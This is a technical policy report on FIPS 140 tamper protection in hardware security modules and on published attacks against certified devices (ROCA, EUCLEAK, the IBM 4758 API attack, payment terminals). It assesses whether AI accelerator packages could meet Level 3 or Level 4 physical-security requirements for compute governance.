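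The follow-on hardware with the mesh received its own Level 4 certificate in September 2000. IBM then continued the line with the 4764, 4765, 4767, 4769 and 4770. In the 4765, which reached Level 4 in 2011, IBM mounted a sealed security unit on an ordinary circuit board and set the boundary at the unit's outer surface, so the envelope had to enclose only part of the card. The newest of these models, the 4770, received its Level 4 certificate in August 2023, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023).

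### What makes a 4770 erase its keys

IBM (2023) classifies abnormal events as "soft" or "hard" in the 4770's security policy. In a soft event, the card keeps its secrets but stops working until conditions return to normal. In a hard event, the card destroys its secrets and permanently stops working.

| Condition | Soft event: card stops, keys survive | Hard event: keys destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
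| Heat | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | Below 4.76 V on the 5 V supply | Below 2.4 V from the battery |
| High voltage | Above 5.89 V on the 5 V supply | Above 6.28 V on the 5 V supply, or 4.2 V on the 3.3 V supply or battery |

Penetrating the mesh and changing the temperature unreasonably fast are also hard events. IBM's list for the 4770 does not include radiation, and the standard does not require a radiation sensor.

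With two thresholds, the card can shut down before it has to zeroise. If a fan fails and the card passes 83 °C, it shuts down, which removes much of its heat and gives the operator a chance to fix the fan before the card reaches 90 °C and zeroises. The margin is only seven degrees, though, and the zeroisation limits also apply in storage, so shipping the card in an unheated aircraft hold at −45 °C would make it unusable.

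The temperature limits also protect the potting. The laboratory tested the card's hardness at −42 °C and 93 °C, slightly beyond the temperatures at which the card erases its keys, even allowing for the sensors' stated tolerances. If an attacker tried to soften the potting or make it more brittle by heating or cooling the card beyond the tested range, the card would erase its keys before leaving that range.

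The erasure takes less than a millisecond, partly because there is little to erase. The card's private device key, which proves that the card is genuine, is encrypted in flash memory, and the short key that decrypts it is in a small battery-backed memory designed for fast erasure. Customers' keys mostly stay on the host computer in encrypted form. When the tamper circuit clears the battery-backed memory, the encrypted keys elsewhere become useless. The circuit works independently of the card's main firmware, so a firmware fault should not prevent the erasure.

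The public keys remain in flash, where signatures protect them against substitution. Even if an attacker did substitute them, the 4770 could not finish starting up without the secrets it has lost. A governed accelerator would also benefit from needing its identity key to start, because otherwise its owner could still use it for unreported work after the key was erased.

IBM gives these temperatures to the nearest degree but does not give the spacing of the mesh or the smallest hole it can detect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding tamper-protected rule-checking hardware to AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne say that Level 4 vendors publish little about their tamper features, and suspect that the vendors rely partly on secrecy. The public documents do not contain enough detail to check the laboratory's judgement about the mesh,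 so a buyer must trust it.

### Batteries and the alternatives

The batteries that keep the 4770's envelope working are on a separate small card. IBM tells operators to check for low-battery warnings as often as possible and to replace a weak battery as soon as they can.

If nobody replaces the battery, its voltage eventually falls below 2.4 V and the card destroys its secrets. The card has to do this because an attacker could otherwise wait for the battery to run down and then drill into the card undetected. Replacing batteries is a minor chore for an operator with a few HSMs, but a company with 100,000 accelerators would need to keep track of every spare in every warehouse, and could lose a working accelerator each time it missed a replacement.

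Petrie and Aarne mention sensing damage to an envelope by measuring the resistance of a conductive mesh, the capacitance of a conductor that winds around the enclosure, or the way radio waves travel inside it. The first two methods can work with a simple circuit. The radio method might suit an enclosure with openings for air, but testers have so far used only metal probes on the cited prototype. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so an attacker cannot disable the protection by defeating one circuit.

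A physically unclonable function (PUF) could avoid the need for a battery. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations, such as the exact electrical properties of one mesh. The device measures these each time it starts and stores no key while it is off. If someone cuts the mesh while the device is off, the measurements change and the device cannot reconstruct the key. Johannes Obermaier and Vincent Immler cover the move from batteries to PUF-based envelopes in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018).

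Petrie and Aarne point out that reconstructing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device, so the envelope would need active sensors as well. They add that the reconstructed key has to pass through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it.

It is unclear whether such an envelope could satisfy the Level 4 rule that tamper circuitry must keep working while the module contains critical SSPs. A vendor could argue that a switched-off PUF device contains no critical SSPs, because the key does not exist until the next startup. IBM and Private Machines, the other Level 4 vendor in Petrie and Aarne's count, both use batteries.

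### A small server inside a sensing membrane

The company Private Machines has come closest to putting general-purpose computing inside a Level 4 envelope. Its ENFORCER R1 is a metal box large enough to hold a compact server motherboard, memory and storage. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) classifies it as a multiple-chip standalone module.

Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) describes a box within a box. The outer box forms the cryptographic boundary, and a tamper-sensitive membrane completely covers the inner box. A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks the signal that returns. Any break in the membrane changes the returned signal, and the Security Anchor then erases its secrets. Because the signal is unpredictable, an attacker cannot bypass a section of membrane by feeding in a constant voltage.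 The Security Anchor also has temperature and voltage sensors and a protective shield built into the chip, and an external battery keeps it powered.

The server is optional, and Private Machines offers a choice of about 30 motherboards. A box can hold up to 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state storage. The company's description of the configurations doesn't include a power rating for the server, but the model numbers match compact Supermicro boards, and processors on such boards generally draw about 10 to 100 watts. Nearly all of that heat has to cross the membrane, because the two ribbon cables can carry very little of it.

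The certificate covers much less than this description suggests, because Private Machines excluded the server from the FIPS requirements. It used the rule on excluded components, which an accelerator vendor might also try to apply to HBM. Under the policy, the server must stay off while the box is a validated module. If someone turns the server on, the Security Anchor permanently records that the box has lost its certificate, an external light turns blue, and most of the stored secrets are lost. The Security Anchor's services still work afterwards, but the owner cannot restore the validation.

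*Private Machines*, a partner page from the software company HashiCorp, advertises a related model as the first Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server". For the R1, at least, the validated part was a key manager in a box that also contained a switched-off server. The laboratory confirmed that the envelope protects the Security Anchor's keys, but did not need to examine the server's software or check that the membrane remains reliable after years next to a hot processor.

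The R1 is still useful evidence for accelerators because it shows that an envelope around something the size of a small computer can pass at Level 4. But its certificate is not a precedent for validating a running computer. If a vendor excluded an accelerator's compute dies on the same terms, nobody could use the certified accelerator.

CyberSecTools' directory entry *Private Machines Inc* describes the R1's successor, the ENFORCER R2, as an HSM "engineered to meet" Level 4 under FIPS 140-3, with full x86 computing, so it can run ordinary server software. If it earns a certificate with the server running, it would be the best available precedent for an accelerator vendor.

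### Entrust's nShield 5s

Entrust's nShield 5s is built much more simply than the IBM cards. It is a plug-in card whose components sit under hard, opaque epoxy on both sides of the circuit board. According to Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), the boundary follows the outer edge of the epoxy and the surface of a heat sink. The card is Level 3 overall and for physical security.

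The nShield's metal heat sink forms part of its protective covering, so Entrust did not have to fit a protective layer between the heat sink and the air. An accelerator's lid or cold plate could also form part of the covering at Level 3. The nShield is far easier to cool, though. Entrust's *PCIe HSM Server Compatibility Requirements* gives its power as 24 watts, which air moving at 1.9 metres per second can carry away.

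The card's sensors shut it down, without erasing anything, if the temperature falls below 2 °C or rises above 95 °C, or if the voltage falls below 8 V or rises above 14.5 V. The laboratory tested the epoxy's hardness at 0 °C and 95 °C. An attacker could switch the card off and chill it to −40 °C, a temperature at which nobody has tested the epoxy and no sensor would react.

Entrust's policy gives only one way to zeroise keys, a factory reset that an operator starts by command. It does not include automatic erasure when someone damages the epoxy, which Level 3 allows because a solid block has no cover to open. Some of the most important keys are stored in flash memory in plaintext, including the one the card uses to sign statements about its own configuration, so the epoxy is the main physical barrier between an attacker and those keys. Entrust tells customers to inspect the epoxy for damage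 every month.

For a governed accelerator, that signing key would be the identity key, and the monthly inspection would be of little use if the owner did it.

### Crypto4A's QASM

Crypto4A's QASM is also rated Level 3 but has a different design. It has an aluminium housing and goes inside the company's larger security appliances. The *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* classifies it as multiple-chip standalone, even though customers receive it inside another product. The embodiment therefore depends on how the vendor presents the module's protection as well as on where the module is installed.

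The QASM has two tamper labels, applied at the factory, that provide visible evidence of tampering. It also contains two anti-tamper processors, each with its own root key. When they detect an intrusion, the module erases both root keys and two other keys. Every other stored key then becomes unreadable because it is encrypted, directly or indirectly, under the root keys. One of the erased keys also decrypts the firmware, so the module can no longer load its normal software. The anti-tamper processors keep cycling their root keys in memory, probably so that no trace of a key builds up in one place.

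This response is close to that of the IBM 4770, but its triggers differ. Crypto4A's chapter on physical security lists only the labels, and does not explain whether the sensors would detect a drill coming through the aluminium as well as someone opening the housing. Level 3 requires only that the opening be detected. The module shuts down but keeps its keys at its temperature limits of −10 °C and 70 °C, and the laboratory tested hardness at the same two temperatures.

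Crypto4A built the QASM around a general-purpose chip from AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ family and was responsible for the housing, the anti-tamper processors and the validation. This division of work between AMD and Crypto4A is the one AMD's primer describes.

### The physical difference between Level 3 and Level 4

The QASM and the nShield, both Level 3 devices, differ considerably, but neither needs the continuously powered sensing envelope of a Level 4 multiple-chip module.

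| | IBM 4770 | ENFORCER R1 | nShield 5s | QASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 | FIPS 140-3 |
| Embodiment | Multiple-chip embedded | Multiple-chip standalone | Multiple-chip embedded | Multiple-chip standalone |
| Overall level | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical level | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Main barrier | Sensing mesh | Sensing membrane around an inner metal box | Epoxy and heat sink | Aluminium housing with labels |
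| Automatic erasure on intrusion | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| Power | At most 75 W | – | 24 W | – |
| Operating temperature | 0 to 83 °C | – | 2 to 95 °C | −10 to 70 °C |
| Storage temperature | −38 to 90 °C | – | – | – |
| Hardness tests | −42 and 93 °C | – | 0 and 95 °C | −10 and 70 °C |

A dash means no comparable figure is available. The operating temperatures are the points at which each module shuts down, and they probably refer to sensors inside the module, since few data centres get anywhere near 95 °C. The 75 watts for the IBM card is an upper bound, because apart from its battery the card draws power only from its expansion slot, and these slots supply at most 75 watts. IBM sells standard-power and low-power versions, and both may use much less.

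All the power figures are far below the thousand watts or more of a current accelerator.

### Level 4 certificates in late 2026

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating in 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. They do not list the devices, but four certificates fit: two for versions of the IBM 4769, one for the 4770 and one for the ENFORCER R1. All four were for FIPS 140-2, and none is still active. The R1's certificate expired on 23 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. The IBM certificates were active until 21 September at the latest, when CMVP moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 modules to the historical list.

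The number of active Level 4 hardware certificates in December 2026 is therefore probably zero or one. If there is one, it most likely belongs to the ENFORCER R2, which sec-certs recorded as waiting for a FIPS 140-3 review in September 2025. CMVP has had time to finish that review, but it is not clear whether it has.

IBM could also have obtained a new certificate, although there is no sign of one from its usual laboratory, atsec. The newer entries in atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, which run to August 2026, include only two at Level 4, both for IBM cards under FIPS 140-2. The ten most recent entries in atsec's *FIPS 140-3 Testing*, all from November, are at Levels 1 and 2. A certificate issued between those dates, or through another laboratory, would not appear in either list.

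A count based on overall levels also leaves out any module that reached Level 4 for physical security but scored lower elsewhere.

A rule that required an active Level 4 certificate would currently leave buyers with at most one supplier, even though the IBM cards did not become weaker on 21 September.

### Why so few vendors reach Level 4

Weak demand is probably the main reason more HSMs aren't built to Level 4. Entrust and Crypto4A both took new HSMs through FIPS 140-3 at Level 3, as did Utimaco (*u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*). These companies specialise in protecting keys and could presumably build a sensing envelope if enough customers would pay for it. Most HSMs sit in locked rooms, where an attacker would have little chance to drill into one unnoticed.

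An overall rating of Level 4 also requires more than physical protection. For example, FIPS 140-3 requires operators to log in with multi-factor authentication at Level 4. A company that has built a good envelope may still settle for Level 3 overall to avoid the additional work.

Level 4 devices are also easier to ruin by accident. A dead battery or very low temperatures during delivery can permanently destroy a 4770. Private Machines will not reinitialise an ENFORCER R1 after a tamper event, even an accidental one. Customers therefore need spare devices and reliable backups of their keys. By contrast, an nShield that overheats shuts down with its keys intact.

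Heat also limits the market by discouraging vendors from putting faster processors inside an envelope, though it matters little for a card that signs transactions.

IBM can bear these costs more easily than most companies because it supports its cards on its own mainframes, as sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* notes for one model, and can spread the engineering costs over a product line that has lasted more than 25 years. But Private Machines, a smaller company, has also passed at Level 4. The small number of certificates therefore suggests a small market more than an engineering barrier, at least for devices that use no more power than a desktop computer.

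## Attacks on certified devices

Researchers have broken into products with FIPS certificates at Levels 2, 3 and 4, usually without getting past the casing. In most of the best-known cases, they found a mistake in the product's software or cryptography.

Many attacks on certified devices exploit logical failures by sending commands or doing calculations. Fewer rely on side channels, such as electromagnetic emissions, or on physical access to wires that the designers left exposed.

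### The Level 4 card and its banking interface

The IBM 4758 had the highest rating of these products. Banks sent it commands through the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a programming interface that IBM supplied free with the card. Bond's 2001 paper *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* described weaknesses in the CCA and in a second product, the Visa Security Module.

Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, explain that an attacker can break the designer's security policy by sending a security processor valid commands in an unexpected sequence. The 4758's mesh and sensors could not detect this attack because it did not disturb the hardware.

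Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, tested a practical version of the attack in a simulated bank. The attack took one 10-minute session with the card and then two computing runs of 5 to 37 hours each on a $995 circuit board. It could extract the key a bank uses to calculate customers' PINs from their account numbers. IBM responded with a new version of the CCA that blocked each technique.

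The attacker also needed help from inside the bank. The University of Cambridge's Q&A page *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* estimates that three or four people in a bank might have the necessary permissions. The owner of a governed accelerator would not need to recruit an insider, because the owner's staff would control the computer that sends commands to the accelerator.

The Level 4 validation did not cover the CCA. The card's security policy (IBM, 2000) lists the validated software as Miniboot, the code that starts the card. The Cambridge researchers therefore accepted that they had not broken the FIPS validation, but they asked what assurance a bank gets from a certificate that excludes the interface the bank uses.

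Clayton and Bond found one of the flaws only when they tried to carry out the attack, although Bond had already analysed the interface on paper. A regulator that only reviewed documents describing an accelerator's commands might miss similar flaws.

### USB drives that unlocked without the password

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS announced that it could recover the data on several encrypted USB drives within seconds, whatever password the owner had chosen. According to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Cerified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*, SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston confirmed the problem in January 2010.

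Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* gives the drives' rating as FIPS 140-2 Level 2. Kingston recalled its affected models, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) notes that some uncertified drives from the same companies also had the flaw.

In its initial analysis, NIST attributed the fault to the software that authorised decryption, which was outside the certified module. Verbatim also blamed the host computer's application and said the drive's hardware was unaffected.

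That explanation is probably correct about where the mistake was, but it does not fully excuse the drives' design. A drive that releases its data to someone without the password is relying on outside software to decide who gets access. NIST itself said it was considering whether to change the certification process.

An accelerator could have the same weakness if its licence check ran in the driver on the owner's server.

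### A remote attack on a Level 3 HSM

In 2019, the security team at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, showed that it could extract every key from a commercial HSM. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) identifies the product as a SafeNet ProtectServer with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validation. Its maker, Gemalto, confirmed this and fixed the flaws.

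Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities in a hardware security module (HSM). They were memory errors in the code that handled commands from the host, and at least one let an attacker run code on the HSM without logging in. The HSM's main process ran with full privileges on a 2009 version of Linux, with little to limit the damage from such an error.

A separate flaw in the update process let the attacker bypass the firmware signature check. Ledger used it to install a backdoor that survived later updates and could also make the HSM generate predictable keys. Ledger does not report the cost of the work.

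The attack required control of the host computer but no physical access to the HSM. An attacker would have to break into a bank's server to get that control, but the owner of a governed accelerator normally has it already because they run the server.

The surviving backdoor would also be a problem for a regulator that ordered owners to install a security update. If an owner had compromised an accelerator before the update, the accelerator might report the new firmware version while still running the owner's code.

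This case is harder to dismiss as outside the scope of validation, because the standard has requirements for logging in and for checking firmware, and both protections failed. But a laboratory mainly confirms that such functions work as specified. It need not test the module with large numbers of malformed commands, which is how Ledger found the memory errors.

### Weak keys from certified chips

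Some certified devices have generated keys that anyone could break remotely. An RSA private key depends on two secret primes, and the public key contains their product. Recovering the primes from the product should be impractical, but can become easy if the device chooses them badly.

In 2013, Bernstein et al. recovered 184 private keys from public keys generated by Taiwanese citizens' government-issued smart cards. The manufacturer and the certification authority both advertised the cards as having passed stringent certifications. The keys were recoverable because of a faulty random number generator that fell far short of the standards. Only some cards had the defect, so it seems to have arisen in manufacturing. A laboratory that tests a few good samples cannot rule out bad units in later production.

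A larger case came in 2017, when researchers from Masaryk University in Brno and two partner institutions found that a software library on Infineon security chips generated primes with a recognisable structure, apparently to save time. They called the flaw ROCA. According to *Public disclosure*, by Masaryk's CRoCS group, it had been present since at least 2012 in devices with certificates under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, a separate international scheme for evaluating security products.

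CRoCS estimated that recovering a private key on rented computers would cost at most $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key, and half as much on average. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher.

Neither of these attacks requires access to the device. If an accelerator's identity key had such a flaw, anyone with the public key could calculate the private key and forge reports. A tamper detection envelope would not detect the attack, and every accelerator using the same library would be vulnerable.

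The ROCA keys encrypted and signed correctly, so a laboratory that checked only whether they worked would have found nothing wrong. FIPS 140-2 had rules for generating keys, but it is unclear whether laboratories applied them to this library. The researchers found the flaw by statistically analyzing many keys exported from smart cards, without taking a chip apart. A regulator could run the same kind of test on accelerators' public keys before the accelerators leave the factory.

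### A side channel that evaluators missed for 14 years

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab reported another flaw he had found in Infineon's library. One step in creating a digital signature took a slightly different time depending on a secret number, so someone who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step could work out the private key.

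Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attack took a few minutes of measurements and about a day of computing. The equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche also used a faster oscilloscope worth about €30,000 more, but believed the cheaper one would have been enough. The largest cost was probably labour, as the project lasted two years with long breaks.

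Every YubiKey 5 with older firmware was vulnerable, including the FIPS version. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM from Yubico. Infineon developed a fix for its library, and Yubico had already moved the YubiKey to a different library.

The chips and library vulnerable to EUCLEAK had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the highest or second-highest grade of vulnerability assessment. Evaluators at these grades look for side channels, whereas FIPS laboratories have no approved tests for them. This is evidence that adding side-channel tests to FIPS 140-3 would help less than one might hope.

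The 80 evaluations were probably far from independent. Roche's list includes many renewals for the same chip families and several chips with the same version of the library, so evaluators may have relied on earlier work. A new team with no earlier report to consult might have been more likely to find the flaw.

A hard package might not have prevented the attack. Roche removed the plastic around the devices but placed the probe without opening a chip package. However, a colleague had trouble opening the FIPS version of the YubiKey and destroyed it, so a tougher case may increase the number of devices an attacker needs.

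Roche used a programmable smart card with a similar chip to learn how the library worked, because the card's private keys could be set in advance. An accelerator owner might similarly practise on development boards or older models. The measurements could be harder to make on a large, hot package with many circuits running at once, but the owner would have months to make them.

Other security companies have since taken up the work. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the consultancy NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK after being asked to.

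### Payment terminals with tamper meshes

The clearest physical failure comes from outside the FIPS programme. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two widely used British payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. Its rules required at least one of these to be true:

- Defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
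- The terminal would detect someone inserting a device to steal PINs.
- Inserting such a device would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting it would cost more than $25,000.

Neither terminal met any of them. The Cambridge team reached the wire between the customer's card and the terminal with a bent paperclip in one terminal and a needle in the other. Card details and PINs travelled along that wire unencrypted, so a criminal who tapped it could make a working copy of the card's magnetic strip. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, puts the cost of the equipment for recording and analysing transactions at a couple of hundred pounds.

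The tamper protections mostly worked as designed. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, a sensor mesh across its circuit board and a second mesh around its potted processor. These protected the banks' keys fairly well, but the designers had left a way to reach the customers' data. The team repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and did not trigger the tamper detection.

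An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the individual parts of a closely related product met or exceeded good practice. But nobody had told the engineers how their part fitted into the security of the whole terminal. The researchers recommend a short document that lists every boundary each piece of sensitive data crosses and what protects it there. For an accelerator, the document would have to cover model weights in the HBM and measurements sent to the root of trust.

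The banks' trade association, APACS, denied that the evaluations were defective. It argued that tampering was harder than Drimer and colleagues described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. It kept the terminals in service. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

The evaluation was difficult to check because APACS had approved the Ingenico using a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. People described the terminal as "Common Criteria evaluated", but the British certification body, GCHQ, had not certified it and knew nothing about it. A FIPS buyer can look up a module's certificate and security policy, although the laboratory's report is usually private too.

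Drimer and colleagues also blamed the incentives. A manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has reason to prefer a cheap, lenient one. FIPS vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, though CMVP's review provides some check. Where users cannot evaluate devices themselves, the team prefers a "hostile laboratory" with no interest in pleasing the vendor.

### How the failures compare

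Five of the seven cases are logical failures:

| Device | Certification | Type of failure | Stated cost | Did the evaluation cover what failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, 2001 | FIPS 140-1 Level 4 | Logical | $995 board, plus an insider | No |
| Payment terminals, 2008 | Visa approval | Physical | Paperclip or needle, plus about £200 of equipment | Yes |
| Encrypted USB drives, 2009 | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Logical | – | No, according to NIST |
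| Taiwanese smart cards, 2013 | Several advertised | Logical | – | Yes, but perhaps not the defective units |
| Infineon chips, ROCA, 2017 | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria | Logical | Up to $76 or $40,000 per key | Unclear |
| SafeNet ProtectServer, 2019 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Logical | – | Partly |
| Infineon chips, EUCLEAK, 2024 | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | Side channel | About €10,000 of equipment | Yes |

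A dash means that no figure is available.

A higher physical rating would not have prevented any of the five logical failures, because the attackers never needed to open a device. Three of the affected products had ratings from Level 2 to Level 4. Better casings might have prevented the terminal attacks, but only if the designers had extended the protection to the card's data line.

The pattern partly reflects how researchers choose their targets. A logical attack leaves the device intact, so a small team can keep trying on one sample and then demonstrate the result on others. Physical attacks often destroy expensive samples. The cases are therefore better evidence of common logical flaws than of strong physical protections.

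They are also weak evidence of how often certified devices fail, because determined outside teams have probably never examined most of the modules that CMVP has validated. Uncertified products may well have more flaws, since a vendor preparing for validation must at least document its design and correct the problems the laboratory finds.

### The defence of certification

Defenders of certification reply that a certificate shows only that a device passed particular tests. Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, complained that people misread it as "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." Ansper (2017) similarly said in a presentation on ROCA that certification does not establish security against all known and unknown threats.

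This is a good defence of the 4758's certificate, because the attack exploited neither the hardware nor Miniboot, which the laboratory had examined. It is also a reasonable defence of the USB drives' certificates, if NIST's initial analysis was right.

In the other two cases, the evaluators missed something within their scope. Visa's rules specifically covered PIN-stealing devices, and the evaluators of Infineon's chips were supposed to look for side channels. Drimer and colleagues suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could have met Visa's rules, which would mean that the laboratories approved products that could not have met the requirements.

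Ledger said that the flaws it found were in the implementation, that the vendor had quickly fixed them, and that they did not call the idea of an HSM into question. That is fair, since a fixed HSM still protects keys better than an ordinary server. But a vendor can fix only the flaws that someone reports, and the owner of a governed accelerator would have a strong reason to keep any flaw they found secret.

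Knowing that the mesh was intact would have been little help to a bank that lost its PIN keys through the CCA. A regulator would therefore need to make sure that the validated module includes the code that enforces the rules, and then have someone attack that code.

### The evidence on Level 4 envelopes

None of these attacks defeated a Level 4 envelope. The Cambridge researchers described a physical attack on the 4758 as "hard". Their judgment is useful evidence because they wanted to break the card, but they already had a much easier attack and had no need to test the envelope.

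A lack of published attacks on such an envelope would be weak evidence that none is possible, because very few products have reached Level 4 and samples are expensive. The 4758 cost about $4,000, and a failed attempt could permanently disable it. By comparison, the Cambridge team bought its payment terminals for less than $20 each. Ledger similarly says that HSMs in general lack independent research because they are expensive and usually kept in secure locations.

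Successful attacks may also go unreported. An intelligence agency that could open a Level 4 device would want to keep using the method, and a criminal would have no reason to publish it.

EUCLEAK describes a flaw in Infineon's chips that went unreported for 14 years, even though the chips are far more common than Level 4 HSMs and evaluators studied them repeatedly. A weakness in a rare envelope with a secret design could plausibly go unreported for longer.

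The main evidence that Level 4 envelopes work is therefore the laboratory's tests, which use limited samples and tools. A regulator could get better evidence by buying a few dozen devices, giving them to an independent team with semiconductor equipment, and paying a large reward for an extracted key. If a well-funded team with the vendor's drawings failed, that would be much more informative than a lack of published attacks.

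## Which level an accelerator package could reach

A current accelerator package could probably reach Level 3 for physical security if its vendor redesigned the lid, the adhesive and the voltage sensors. Level 4 is much harder if CMVP treats the package as a multiple-chip module, because a tamper detection envelope like those on existing HSMs would trap the heat. An envelope could still work if it went around the cold plate or the whole circuit board.

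This is an engineering estimate based on specifications and typical material properties, not on laboratory tests. It assumes that:

- the package has a metal lid, two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and liquid cooling;
- the physical boundary is the outside of the package, and the keys are in a root of trust on one compute die;
- the 2012 requirements apply;
- CMVP treats the package as a multiple-chip module at Level 4, except in the last row of the table.

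The requirements come mainly from atsec's one-page table (2019) and its comparison of FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 (2024), with details from NIST's 2009 draft. "In conflict with function" means that the usual way of meeting the requirement would stop the accelerator from working.

| Level | Requirement | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering | Met | The H100 has at least physical Level 2, although its boundary may not be the package |
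| 2 | Internals hidden from view | Met | The lid and substrate are opaque |
| 3 | Covering whose removal would wreck the module | Reachable with redesign | Ordinary lids can come off without harming the dies |
| 3 | Hardness at the temperature extremes | Reachable with redesign | Hard adhesives can crack as the parts expand and shrink |
| 3 | Zeroisation when someone opens a cover | Met | The lid is bonded on, so there is no cover to open |
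| 3 | Openings that block probing | Reachable with redesign | Some lids have a small gap that lets gas escape |
| 3 | Identifiable seals | Met | A bonded lid needs no seals |
| 3 | Sensor or test for abnormal temperature | Met | Accelerators already shut down when they overheat, and a laboratory can test the cold |
| 3 | Sensor or test for abnormal voltage | Reachable with redesign | Normal changes in load look like attacks |
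| 4 | Envelope across the cooled face | In conflict with function | A plastic sensing film would overheat the dies |
| 4 | Envelope around the sides and underneath | Reachable with redesign | Thousands of contacts must pass through it |
| 4 | Monitoring whenever keys are present | Reachable with redesign | The package needs a battery |
| 4 | Immediate zeroisation | Reachable with redesign | The main key must sit in memory that erases quickly |
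| 4 | Sensors for both temperature and voltage | Reachable with redesign | The vendor can no longer choose a laboratory test instead |
| 4 | Protection against induced faults | Reachable with redesign | NVIDIA has countermeasures, but Level 2 does not require tests of them |
| 4, as a single chip | Coating that resists force and solvents | Reachable with redesign | CMVP would have to accept a bonded metal lid as a coating |

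The one conflict is enough to keep a multiple-chip package from Level 4, since the envelope has to protect it from every direction.

### Heat through a sensing film

All the heat that leaves through the top of the package would have to cross any film placed there. The film's effect on temperature follows from a simple formula:

temperature rise = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

NVIDIA gives the server-board version of the H100 a power of 700 W and a die area of 814 square millimetres. If the film is plastic, 0.1 mm thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK), the temperature rise across it is 700 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.000814), or about 430 K. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.) If the lid spread the heat perfectly evenly over 60 by 60 mm before it reached the film, the rise would be about 97 K.

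Newer accelerators make this worse. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) put NVIDIA's Rubin at up to 2,300 W in *Vera Rubin* and describe its two compute dies as "reticle-sized", meaning each is about as large as a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. That limit is roughly 858 square millimetres, so the two dies together probably cover about 1,700. Rubin's package is probably larger than 60 by 60 mm, so the table also includes an 80 by 80 mm lid.

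| Accelerator | Power | Area carrying the heat | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | Die, 814 mm² | 430 K |
| H100 | 700 W | 60 × 60 mm | 97 K |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | Two dies, about 1,700 mm² | 680 K |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 60 × 60 mm | 320 K |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 80 × 80 mm | 180 K |
| Rubin, lower power setting | 1,800 W | 80 × 80 mm | 140 K |

The die-only figures are somewhat too high because the HBM and other chiplets produce part of the heat, and the whole-lid figures are too low because no lid spreads heat perfectly.

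None of these rises is acceptable, because coolant at 40 °C and a die limit of 105 °C leave 65 K for the entire path from silicon to coolant, and the existing layers already use much of that. AMD's competing MI455X would have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its projected power as 1,700 W, which would mean a rise of about 130 K even over an 80 by 80 mm lid.

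The same film is harmless on an HSM, because a card that gives off 75 W through a 100 by 100 mm area would warm up by less than 4 K.

To add no more than 5 K to Rubin's temperature with an 80 by 80 mm lid, a plastic film would have to be thinner than 3 micrometres, and a film that thin would probably be too fragile. A vendor could in principle print the sensing grid on aluminium nitride instead, a ceramic that conducts heat at around 170 W/mK. A 0.1 mm sheet of it directly over Rubin's dies would add less than 1 K. However, a sheet that thin is brittle, and the package would flex with every change in load. If the grid cracked, the module would treat the crack as an attack and erase the keys. The sheet would also need another layer of thermal paste or solder, which could add several kelvins more.

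Unless someone develops a reliable ceramic layer, the envelope has to avoid the heat path. It can do so in two ways:

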